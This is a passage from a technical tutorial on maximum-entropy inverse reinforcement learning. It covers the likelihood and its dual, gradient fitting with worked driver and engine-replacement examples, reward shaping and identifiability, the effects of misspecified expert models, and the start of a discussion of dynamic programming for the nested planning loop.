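A statistician would instead assume that the expert follows the soft-Q policy $\pi_w$ for some unknown reward $r_w$, and look for the $w$ that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of $\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)$ over its steps, plus environment terms that do not depend on $w$. With discounting, Gleave and Toyer multiply the term for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The result is no longer the logarithm of a proper probability, but without this weighting the likelihood would not match the discounted entropy problem.

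Substituting $\log\pi_w=Q_{\text{soft}}-V_{\text{soft}}$ and then the soft Bellman equation for $Q_{\text{soft}}$ gives

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_w(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t\gamma^t r_w(s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)\Big).$$

On a road network the next state is certain, so the intermediate soft values cancel as before and only the value of the start state survives. Averaged over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, the log-likelihood is

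$$L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]-V_{\text{soft}}(s_0).$$

If the start state varies, the last term is an average over start states. Without discounting, $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$ is $\log Z$, the log partition function. The first term increases when the demonstrated trajectories score better. The second is a penalty that grows when the other trajectories the expert could have taken score better. Without this penalty, one could improve the fit indefinitely by increasing all rewards at once.

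For a linear reward the first term is $w\cdot\mu_E$, which connects the statistician's problem to Jaynes's. The maximum of $\Lambda(\pi,w)$ over policies is $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)-w\cdot\mu_E$, which equals $-L(w)$. If a policy matches the expert's features, the constraint term in $\Lambda$ is zero, so $\Lambda$ equals the policy's entropy. Therefore, for any $w$, $-L(w)$ is an upper bound on the entropy of every matching policy. In the driver's case, the bound is 1.10 at $\theta=0$ and 1.04 at $\theta=2$. It is lowest at $\theta=\log3$, where it is 0.95, the entropy of the 60-20-20 split.

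Two problems related in this way are called duals. Finding the lowest limit means maximising the likelihood, and the policy that reaches it solves the entropy problem. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence for discounted tasks that never end in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. In full, the dual is a minimum over rewards of a maximum over policies, and the adversarial methods start from this form.

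### Climbing the likelihood

The gradient of the first term in $L(w)$ is just an average over the demonstrations. For the second, differentiating the log-sum-exp gives

$$\nabla V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\sum_a\pi_w(a\mid s)\,\nabla Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a),$$

and $\nabla Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ is $\nabla r_w(s,a)$ plus the discounted average of $\nabla V_{\text{soft}}$ at the next state. Unrolling this to the end of the task turns it into an expectation over trajectories that $\pi_w$ produces. The full gradient is

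$$\nabla L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_w(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla r_w=\phi$ and the gradient is $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w)$, the expert's feature expectations minus those of the current policy. If the expert brakes more often than the policy, the weight on braking goes up. The gradient is zero exactly when these expectations match, which is the constraint from the entropy problem. Computing $\mu(\pi_w)$ requires the policy for the current reward, and finding that policy requires planning in anything larger than a toy problem.

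With three routes, the direct road's probability is $e^\theta/(e^\theta+2)$, so

$$L(\theta)=0.6\,\theta-\log(e^\theta+2),\qquad L'(\theta)=0.6-\frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta+2}.$$

At $\theta=0$ the gradient is $0.6-1/3=0.267$. With a step size of 3, the first updates are as follows.

| Step | $\theta$ | Probability of direct road | Gradient | Average log-probability per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.267 | −1.099 |
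| 1 | 0.80 | 0.527 | 0.073 | −0.961 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.581 | 0.019 | −0.951 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.595 | 0.005 | −0.950 |

The steps shrink as the model's share approaches the driver's, and $\theta$ settles at $\log 3\approx1.10$.

If the driver had taken the direct road on all ten trips, the gradient would be $1-e^\theta/(e^\theta+2)$, which is positive for every $\theta$, so the estimate would grow without limit. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the solution gives every action some probability, and they mention that letting the averages differ by a small amount $\epsilon$ would fix the problem. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 paper gives this fix a statistical form, following a result by Dudík and Schapire, in which uncertainty about the averages becomes a penalty on the size of the weights, here $\epsilon|\theta|$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the ten direct trips give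 the direct road a probability of 0.95 and $\theta=\log38\approx3.64$.

### When there is only one peak

For a linear reward, $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$ is the maximum over policies of $H_{\text{causal}}(\pi)+w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. For each policy, this expression is affine in $w$, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. $L(w)$ is a linear function of $w$ minus $V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)$, so it is concave. Any $w$ where the gradient is zero therefore maximizes the likelihood.

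This argument relies on the soft values cancelling, which they do exactly only if the environment is deterministic or the demonstrations are unlimited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the remainder for other cases. At each step, it is the difference, due to chance, between the soft value of the state the expert reached and the average soft value of the states that might have followed.

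Suppose an expert can either do nothing or toss a fair coin for a prize of unknown value $w$. On ten occasions, they toss the coin five times and win four. The true likelihood depends only on the choices, and tossing five times out of ten suggests that tossing is worth no more than doing nothing, so $w=0$. To match the raw feature average, the model must win on 40 per cent of occasions, so it must toss on 80 per cent of them, which requires $w=2\log4\approx2.77$. If the expert had won on six of the ten occasions, no policy could have matched the average.

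Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the true likelihood, though it seems the better choice, is not concave in general in random environments. Each $\log\pi_w(a\mid s)$ is a difference of two convex functions, $Q_{\text{soft}}$ and $V_{\text{soft}}$, and with random transitions the convex part of $Q_{\text{soft}}$ no longer cancels. The matching objective stays concave, and because luck averages out over $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and computationally tractable here. Ziebart and colleagues had noticed the problem in 2008 and sketched a compromise in a footnote, which fits the model to the raw averages, runs the resulting policy in the known environment, and uses it to improve those averages.

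When the reward is a neural network, the gradient formula still holds and the soft-Q policy is still the model of the expert, but $r_w$ is no longer linear in $w$, so the proof of concavity fails. The smallest example is a "network" in which the direct road's reward is a product of two weights, $\theta=uv$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $v$ times the gradient with respect to $\theta$, and the gradient with respect to $v$ is $u$ times it. Both are zero at $u=v=0$, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves, although the model gives the direct road a probability of 33 per cent and the driver takes it 60 per cent of the time.

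The same problem arises with rewards that are not networks. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds rewards from the distance between a state's features and the parameters. These rewards are not linear in the parameters, so the negative log-likelihood is not guaranteed to be convex.

A linear reward has a fixed set of features, and the fitted policy is the highest-entropy policy that matches the expert's feature expectations. With a neural-network reward, we lose this fixed set as well as concavity, because the network learns its own features during training. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy justification no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

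Theorists have recovered some guarantees for non-linear rewards. Zeng and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a point with zero gradient in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, but not that the point is a good solution. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence to the global optimum for certain very wide two-layer networks. Such a network is nearly linear in its weights close to its random starting point, which restores much of what the linear case provides. But the bound grows as $1/\epsilon^8$, so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound 100 million times larger. The result is more useful as a proof that the method can succeed than as an estimate of training time.

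### What the entropy argument justifies

Ziebart and colleagues gave "least committed" a precise meaning in 2010. In their game, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the expert's actions, and an opponent then picks the expert's true policy from all those that match the known feature expectations. The forecaster's loss is the average negative log-probability of the actions the expert takes. Forecasting with the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes the worst-case loss.

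A forecast of 60-20-20 has a loss of 0.95 however the driver divides trips between the side streets. A forecast of 60-30-10 does better if the driver prefers the first side street, but its loss is 1.23 if the driver takes the second for every side-street trip. Someone who knows only the 60 per cent figure has good reason to choose the even split.

The guarantee is relative to the features and the list of options, both of which someone has to choose. Changing the list can change the estimate even when the driver's behaviour stays the same. If the map showed the two side streets as one road, the same ten trips would give $\theta=\log1.5\approx0.41$. If it showed 100 parallel lanes in their place, the estimate would be $\log150\approx5.01$.

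Jaynes's principle is a rule for an observer with limited information, so deriving the model from it is not evidence that experts behave as the model predicts. A driver who uses the first side street 40 per cent of the time and never uses the second also satisfies the 60 per cent constraint. The model would still predict 20 per cent for each side street, and its average log-probability would be −0.95, compared with −0.67 for a forecaster who knew the true split. Only data on the individual side streets could reveal the error, and correcting it would require a new feature. By contrast, the economists whom Rawat and Rust survey assume Gumbel shocks, which is a claim about people that can be false.

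Feature matching still holds when the model of the expert is wrong. Ziebart and colleagues tested this in 2010 on a simulated helicopter, using five short demonstrations made by adding noise to the actions of an optimal hovering controller. No cost function makes these noisy flights optimal, and the controller obtained from maximum margin planning did badly on the true cost. The optimal controller for the maximum causal entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This was a mild test, because noise around an optimal controller is close to what the soft-Q model assumes. The performance guarantee also requires the true cost to be a weighted sum of the matched features.

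### Staying close to the environment

For random environments, Snoswell and colleagues justify the 2008 trajectory model in another way. Instead of maximising entropy, they look for the distribution over trajectories that is closest to the environment's own weights $q(\tau)$, subject to the same matching constraint:

$$\min_p\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_p[\phi(\tau)]=\mu_E,$$

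where $\phi(\tau)$ is the discounted feature total of a trajectory. With multipliers $w$ for the features and $\nu$ for the total probability, the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ is zero when

$$\log p(\tau)-\log q(\tau)+1-w\cdot\phi(\tau)-\nu=0.$$

Solving for $p$ gives $p(\tau)=q(\tau)\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))/Z$, which is the 2008 formula. The log-likelihood is $w\cdot\mu_E-\log Z$ plus a constant, and it is concave in $w$ even when transitions are random. The derivation connects the model to an earlier method, relative entropy IRL. That method measures closeness to a baseline policy acting in the environment, whereas Snoswell and colleagues use the environment alone. The two methods are identical if the baseline policy is uniformly random and all trajectories have the same length.

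The new justification is exact, but it does not remove the bias towards lucky outcomes. If $p$ comes from a policy, then $p(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities, and without discounting the KL divergence equals minus the causal entropy. Minimising it over policies would therefore recover the soft-Q model. Snoswell and colleagues instead minimise it over all distributions on trajectories, including those that change the odds of the coin.

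In the coin-toss example, with a prize whose true value is 2 and unlimited data from a soft-Q expert, the expert tosses on 73 per cent of occasions and wins on 37 per cent. In the closest distribution with wins on the same 37 per cent of occasions, tosses occur on only 58 per cent of occasions, and 63 per cent of them win. Because the model accounts for some of the wins by raising the chance of winning a toss above one half, it can match the expert's win rate with a lower value for the prize, which it estimates at 0.55.

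## Which rewards fit equally well, and what a wrong expert model does

Even if the soft-Q model describes the expert perfectly and unlimited demonstrations give us the expert's exact policy, we still do not know the reward. The three-route example had a single answer only because we assumed that the side streets had reward 0, which left $\theta$ as the one unknown. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, it has more unknowns than the policy can determine, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state.

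### Reward shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a change to the reward that has this much freedom. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

(Here the reward can also depend on the next state $s'$.) This is called reward shaping. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and loses that potential when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's choices cannot affect. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

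Suppose the fork on the map has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0. Taking the turning then earns 5 more than before, and taking either side street earns 5 less. The totals for the three routes do not change, but a driver with this reward appears to love the turning and hate both side streets.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that shaping does not change the soft-Q policy either. Shaping changes the soft values to $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ and $V_{\text{soft}}(s)-\Phi(s)$, and subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in a state leaves the softmax unchanged. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the converse in 2002, and Cao and colleagues proved it in the entropy-regularized setting. If two rewards $r(s,a)$ give the same soft-Q policy in the same environment, with the same discount factor and temperature,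 they differ only by shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

### The log-policy reward

One choice of potential is especially awkward. If $\Phi = V_{\text{soft}}$, the shaped reward averages to

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\mid s,a\big]-V_{\text{soft}}(s) = Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, is a reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. This holds for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one that picks actions at random. Under this reward, the soft value is zero in every state, so the future never influences a choice. Cao and colleagues note that a constant value function describes a myopic expert. Everything the expert achieved by planning ahead therefore appears as a preference for particular actions.

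For the driver with a 60-20-20 split at temperature 1, the log-policy reward is −0.51 for the direct road, −0.92 for the turning and −0.69 for each side street. The direct route scores −0.51 in total and the other two score −1.61 each. The gap is 1.10, the same as under the true reward, so in this town the log-policy reward is as good as the true one.

The log-policy reward can predict the wrong behaviour when actions lead to different places than before. For example, suppose an expert at temperature 1 chooses between action $a$, which leads to an exit worth 2, and action $b$, which leads to an exit worth 0. The expert picks $a$ with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88 per cent. The log-policy reward is −0.13 for $a$, −2.13 for $b$, and zero at the exits. If the exits are swapped, the expert takes $a$ only 12 per cent of the time. The log-policy reward still predicts 88 per cent, because it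 assigns the value of the better exit to the action that used to reach it.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which holds for any transition probabilities, because their shaped reward depends on $(s,a,s')$. If we keep it in that form, it rewards arriving at the good exit and gives the right prediction after the swap. But in the original environment, $a$ never leads to the bad exit, so the data contain no information about the reward for that transition. Skalse and Abate treat this as a separate source of ambiguity. The reward can be redistributed across next states as long as its average for each state and action stays the same, and it can take any value for transitions that never happen.

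Their measure of the distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. In the training environment, all rewards that fit a soft-Q expert are at distance 0 from each other, so the ambiguity does no harm there. If even one transition probability changes, rewards that fit the same behaviour perfectly can be at distance 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state.

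The temperature cannot be separated from the scale of the reward using choices alone, but it matters once a quantity in known units enters the problem. The ten recorded trips fit a temperature of 1 with $\theta=1.10$ and a temperature of 2 with $\theta=2.20$ equally well. Suppose the council then puts a toll on the direct road that lowers the driver's reward by exactly 1 unit. The direct road's share falls from 60 to 36 per cent if the temperature is 1, but only to 48 per cent if it is 2.

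### Known rewards and changed environments

Economists usually settle the matter by assumption. They choose one action in each state, the anchor, and treat its reward as known. For the bus engines that Harold Zurcher looked after, Kang gives replacement as the anchor. With the anchor's reward set to 0 and the temperature to 1, Magnac and Thesmar's argument runs as follows. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. Since $\log\pi = Q_{\text{soft}}-V_{\text{soft}}$, the soft values must satisfy

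$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = -\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

The only unknown here is $V_{\text{soft}}$, and the equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The other rewards then follow from $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V_{\text{soft}}(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\mid s,a]$. Some estimators that avoid the inner loop start from this equation.

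Suppose a manager replaces new engines 10 per cent of the time and worn ones 50 per cent of the time, with $\gamma=0.9$. Replacing an engine means having a new one in the next period, and keeping it means having a worn one. The anchor equation gives soft values of 23.03 for a new engine and 21.42 for a worn one. The reward is then 3.65 for keeping a new engine and 1.45 for keeping a worn one.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that leaves the possible preferences unrestricted. This is true for fitting, but the anchor's assumed reward can still be wrong. If replacing a worn engine actually has a reward of −1, because the mechanics must also repair what it damaged, the values of keeping become 4.55 and 1.35, while the predicted behaviour stays exactly the same. An error that is the same in every state changes only the overall level of the reward, so the error matters only if it varies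 from state to state.

The alternative is to observe the expert in more than one environment. Suppose the expert from the exit example keeps choosing after the swap. Before the swap, the log-odds of $a$ against $b$ are 2, which equals the difference between the two actions' own rewards plus the difference in value between the exits. After the swap, the exit difference is subtracted instead of added, and the log-odds are −2. Adding the two equations shows that the expert has no preference between the actions themselves, and subtracting them shows that one exit is worth 2 more than the other. The log-policy reward fits the choices before the swap but not those after it.

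Cao and colleagues consider two experts who share a reward and a known temperature but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. They prove that the experts' choices determine the reward up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", which means roughly that no non-trivial shaping in one environment has the same effect as a non-trivial shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if two such shapings do have the same effect, at least two rewards fit everything that both experts do.

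Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal{S}|-1.$$

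The unknowns are the soft values of every state in both environments, $2|\mathcal{S}|$ in total, and the rank is the number of independent equations. The rank can be at most $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the expert's choices. It reached this maximum, 35, in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. It also reached the maximum for a 100-square grid where moves failed to go as intended with probability 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in the other, and for a single grid with two discount factors.

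Random environments are an easy case because everything differs between them. Many real problems contain an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, that changes over time but that the expert can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that we then can't identify the reward, however many experts we observe. A driver may love sunshine, but this doesn't affect which route they choose on any map, so we can't learn it from any record of trips. This ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict routes.

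The rank test also requires the exact transition probabilities. In practice one estimates them, and tiny errors can make a matrix that should fail the test pass it. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version that requires a safety margin proportional to the estimation error. Even then, a unique answer can be wrong if another assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) looked at a small problem with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' policies. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

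A learner who can choose the environments needs only a few to identify the expert's reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm that finds a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ after watching the expert in a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. This suits a laboratory, where an experimenter can redesign a maze between trials, better than a city, which is harder to rearrange.

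A deadline can replace a second environment. At the last step there is no future to plan for, so differences in log-probability are differences in immediate reward. At earlier steps they also depend on what comes next. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses deterministic problems of this kind, in which the reward does not change as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove a version in which a deadline of $d+1$ steps is enough if the expert can stay put in the starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps. If the expert cannot stay put, two loops through the starting state also work, provided their lengths $R$ and $R'$ have no common factor and the deadline is $d+RR'$.

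These conditions exclude environments that cycle through groups of states in a fixed order. For example, a robot that must move to a neighbouring square of a chessboard at every step alternates between black and white. Adding $c$ to the reward of every black square and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every white one does not change its choices, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two rewards. One can also restrict the reward to depend only on the state, which is part of what the adversarial method AIRL needs to recover a reward that transfers to other environments.

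### Fitting the wrong expert

All these results assume that we know how the expert turns a reward into choices. The hard-Q and soft-Q estimates of $\theta$ for the driver, 0.41 and 1.10, both reproduce the 60 per cent share exactly, so we cannot tell from the trips which model is right. But if the council closes one of the side streets, the hard-Q model predicts that the direct road's share will stay at 60 per cent, while the soft-Q model predicts that it will rise to 75 per cent.

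Skalse and Abate worked out which errors of this kind are safe. Assuming unlimited data, they ask whether every reward the learner could return has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, under a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

| Model that the learner assumes | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
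| Perfectly optimal expert | None | None; the ranking is usually unrecoverable even without an error |
| Hard-Q expert | Any, if the real expert takes every action sometimes and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong temperature |
| Soft-Q expert | No simple description | A wrong temperature |

By the weaker standard, the hard-Q model works however the expert makes mistakes, provided that the expert still chooses the best action in each state more often than any other. The soft-Q expert breaks this condition, because it can choose a slightly worse action more often than the best one if that action leaves more choices open.

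An incorrect discount factor is more dangerous than an incorrect temperature. Suppose an expert with $\gamma=0.9$ chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. The later reward is worth $2\times0.9^{10}=0.70$ now, so at temperature 1 the expert takes the immediate one 58 per cent of the time. A learner who assumes $\gamma=0.99$ must infer that the later reward is 0.77 to explain these choices, and so mistakes the expert's impatience for a preference for the smaller reward.

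One might hope that a tiny error in the discount factor would do little damage, but Skalse and Abate prove that there is no such guarantee. Shaping explains why. Let $\gamma$ be the expert's discount factor and $\hat\gamma$ the learner's, and split the shaping term in two:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma-\hat\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is harmless to the learner. The rest is a real reward for arriving at $s'$, and it can be arbitrarily large because nothing limits the potential. With an error of 0.01 and a potential of 1,000, this reward is 10 on every visit. Two experts whose rewards differ by this shaping behave identically, so the learner gives them the same reward and must be badly wrong about at least one. The same happens with any error in the transition probabilities. On Skalse and Abate's scale from 0 to 1, no model that is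 unaffected by shaping or by the redistribution of reward among next states can guarantee an error below 0.5.

These are worst cases, and some are far-fetched. A potential of 1,000 means an enormous reward for entering a state and an almost equal penalty for leaving it, which is a strange thing for a person to want. Skalse and Abate acknowledge a similar weakness in another of their results. They prove that small errors in the observed policy can produce the largest possible error in the reward, but their proof uses rewards very close to zero. If one option is better by only 0.01, an expert at temperature 1 picks it 50.25 per cent of the time, so a little noise in the data can reverse the inferred preference. Few people would mind that error, because the two options are worth almost the same to them.

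In 2023, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan also found that small, carefully constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they proved that, under further assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the expert, and they checked this on simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward, which most problems lack, and a condition called strong log-concavity, which the 2023 paper leaves mostly unexamined. They also object to measuring the error by Euclidean distance, since shaped versions of one reward can be far apart. The disagreement is largely about which rewards to count as candidates. If a few well-chosen features, for example, rule out shaping in advance, better models of people do lead to better estimates of the reward.

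Performance can hold up even when the reward does not. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) study a learner who watches an expert in one environment and then has to act in another, such as a car that learns from the driver of a heavier car. The learner looks for the highest-entropy policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy it would find with demonstrations from its own environment, $\pi_2$ the one it finds with demonstrations from the expert's, and $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward. If the reward depends only on the state,

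$$\big|J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_L(s'\mid s,a)-P_E(s'\mid s,a)\big|,$$

where $P_L$ and $P_E$ are the transition probabilities of the learner and the expert. So a small mismatch does guarantee a small loss. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because it concerns the learner's behaviour in its own environment, which can be good even if the reward behind it would fail elsewhere.

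The bound on the loss depends heavily on the discount factor. Let $R_{\max}=1$ and suppose that 1 per cent of the probability goes to the wrong next state, which makes the sum 0.02. With $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 1.8, and no two policies can differ by more than 20. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 198 out of a possible 200, which is almost no guarantee. The learner may also be unable to match the expert's visits in the first place, as when a heavy car cannot follow the path of a light one. Viano and colleagues give a rank condition for whether matching is possible too, and a more cautious algorithm that trains the learner against an opponent who sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move.

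### Preferences or irrationality?

A wrong model of the expert leads to a wrong reward, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the model cannot be learned from the demonstrations along with the reward without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour. Only the behaviour is observable, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour.

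The driver's trips, for example, fit three planners equally well. The first is a soft-Q planner with $\theta=1.10$, and the second is a planner that prefers low rewards, with $\theta=-1.10$. The third ignores the reward and always picks the routes with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so $\theta$ could have any value. More trips won't distinguish between them, because all three make identical predictions on this map.

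Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not help us choose between pairs that fit equally well. Turning the sensible pair into the perverse one takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of the description. The true account of a human being, with all our biases, is probably much more complicated than either the perverse pair or the one without preferences. An observer who looks for the simplest explanation may therefore settle on an absurd one.

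The argument is sound, but it applies to an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to go on. People routinely infer each other's wishes by assuming that others are built much as they are. They assume that someone who walks to the fridge at midnight is probably hungry, not that the person hates food and acts against their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this sort can resolve the problem, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the data. MaxEnt IRL does this by assuming that the expert takes better actions more often.

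We could instead measure the planner separately, by watching people in tasks where we already know what they want. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the model of the expert and the reward in separate steps, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah's group ran into significant practical difficulties. We could also ask people what they prefer. Statements are also behaviour, so the observer must assume that people mostly mean what they say, but this is easier to defend than a complete theory of how they drive.

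### How people depart from the model

The standard models are wrong in detail. Psychologists have found that people often discount the future hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about short delays, and that they are not risk-neutral. All the models above assume a constant discount factor, and neither the hard-Q nor the soft-Q expert is averse to risk. The practical question is how much these errors distort the inferred reward.

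Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied the effect of a wrong expert model in 2021, using simulated experts. They represented biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which let them compute how each biased expert would behave and then compare the inferred reward with the true one. Treating a systematically biased expert as merely noisy gave much worse estimates of the reward than modelling the bias correctly, and sometimes worse ones than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial guess. They also found that a biased expert can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the bias. For example, the driver's mixed choices gave an estimate of $\theta$, which a perfect optimiser's choices would not have done. With simulated experts, the correct model of the bias is always available to the learner.

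Tests with real people have focused on two faults. Andreea Bobu and colleagues (2020) studied the fault behind the red and blue bus example, in which a softmax counts near-identical options as separate alternatives. This is a serious problem for a robot arm, which can reach a cup along endless slightly different paths. In their model, similar trajectories share probability instead of each adding to the total. The model explained people's choices in a user study better than the standard one did, and it gave more accurate reward estimates in simulations where the true rewards were known.

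Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan (2022) studied errors that persist. A softmax expert makes a fresh random draw at every step, so its mistakes average out, whereas a real person who goes the long way round a table once will probably do it again. Their model draws a whole policy for each person at the start and updates its estimate of that policy as the person acts. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, it predicted people about as well as models trained by imitation, with far less human data. The study tested prediction and teamwork but not recovery of the players' rewards, which is harder to test because real people usually have no true reward on record to compare with the estimate.

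### Predictions that do not need the true reward

Many uses of IRL do not depend on the ambiguous part of the reward. If the environment stays the same, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, $-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$. The log-policy reward therefore gives the correct difference in return between any two policies, provided that we know the temperature. We can also use it to predict choices after an option is removed. If one of the side streets closes, the log-policy reward is −0.51 for the direct road and −1.61 for the remaining side street. This predicts a 75 per cent share for the direct road, as the true reward does.

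The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues developed this idea in 2021 for dynamic discrete choice models, with examples from firms' market entry and exit and farmers' land use. They showed that even when the data do not determine the reward, they can still determine the answers to some counterfactual questions about the firms or farmers, but not others.

Rolland and colleagues give a corresponding test for new environments. If observing an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward, then any reward that fits the old experts gives the right policy there. They tried this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With two experts and 400 states, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Yet the fitted reward correctly predicted investment when productivity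 shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, although the experts had faced only 0.02 and 0.04. When they also supplied the three quantities that made up the firm's reward, they could recover it exactly. In a windy grid, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern.

Two rewards that fit equally well can lead to the same prediction when a subsidy is stated as a fixed amount, but to different predictions when it is stated as a share of the cost. In the earlier example, the manager replaces half of the worn engines, and the two rewards set replacing a worn engine at 0 and −1. A subsidy worth 0.5 for each replacement leads to the same prediction under both, because it adds the same known amount to each. If the subsidy instead covers half the cost, nothing changes under the first reward, which has no cost to halve, while under the second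 the manager replaces worn engines more often.

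## The nested loop: a planning problem for every reward update

Each gradient ascent step on the likelihood requires $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w)$. We can compute the first term once and store it, but the second is an average over every trajectory the expert might have taken under the current reward, so it changes whenever the reward does.

Any real map has too many routes to list. A driver who crosses a square grid of streets, 10 blocks east and 10 blocks north, has 184,756 possible routes, even without detours. With 20 blocks in each direction, there are about 138 billion. The partition function has a term for each route, and a new weight on left turns changes the term for every route that includes one.

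But the routes overlap heavily, since the 20-block grid has only 840 street segments. The total weight of all the ways to finish a trip from a given junction is the same however the driver got there, so an algorithm can compute it once per junction and reuse it. This technique is called dynamic programming.

### The backward and forward passes

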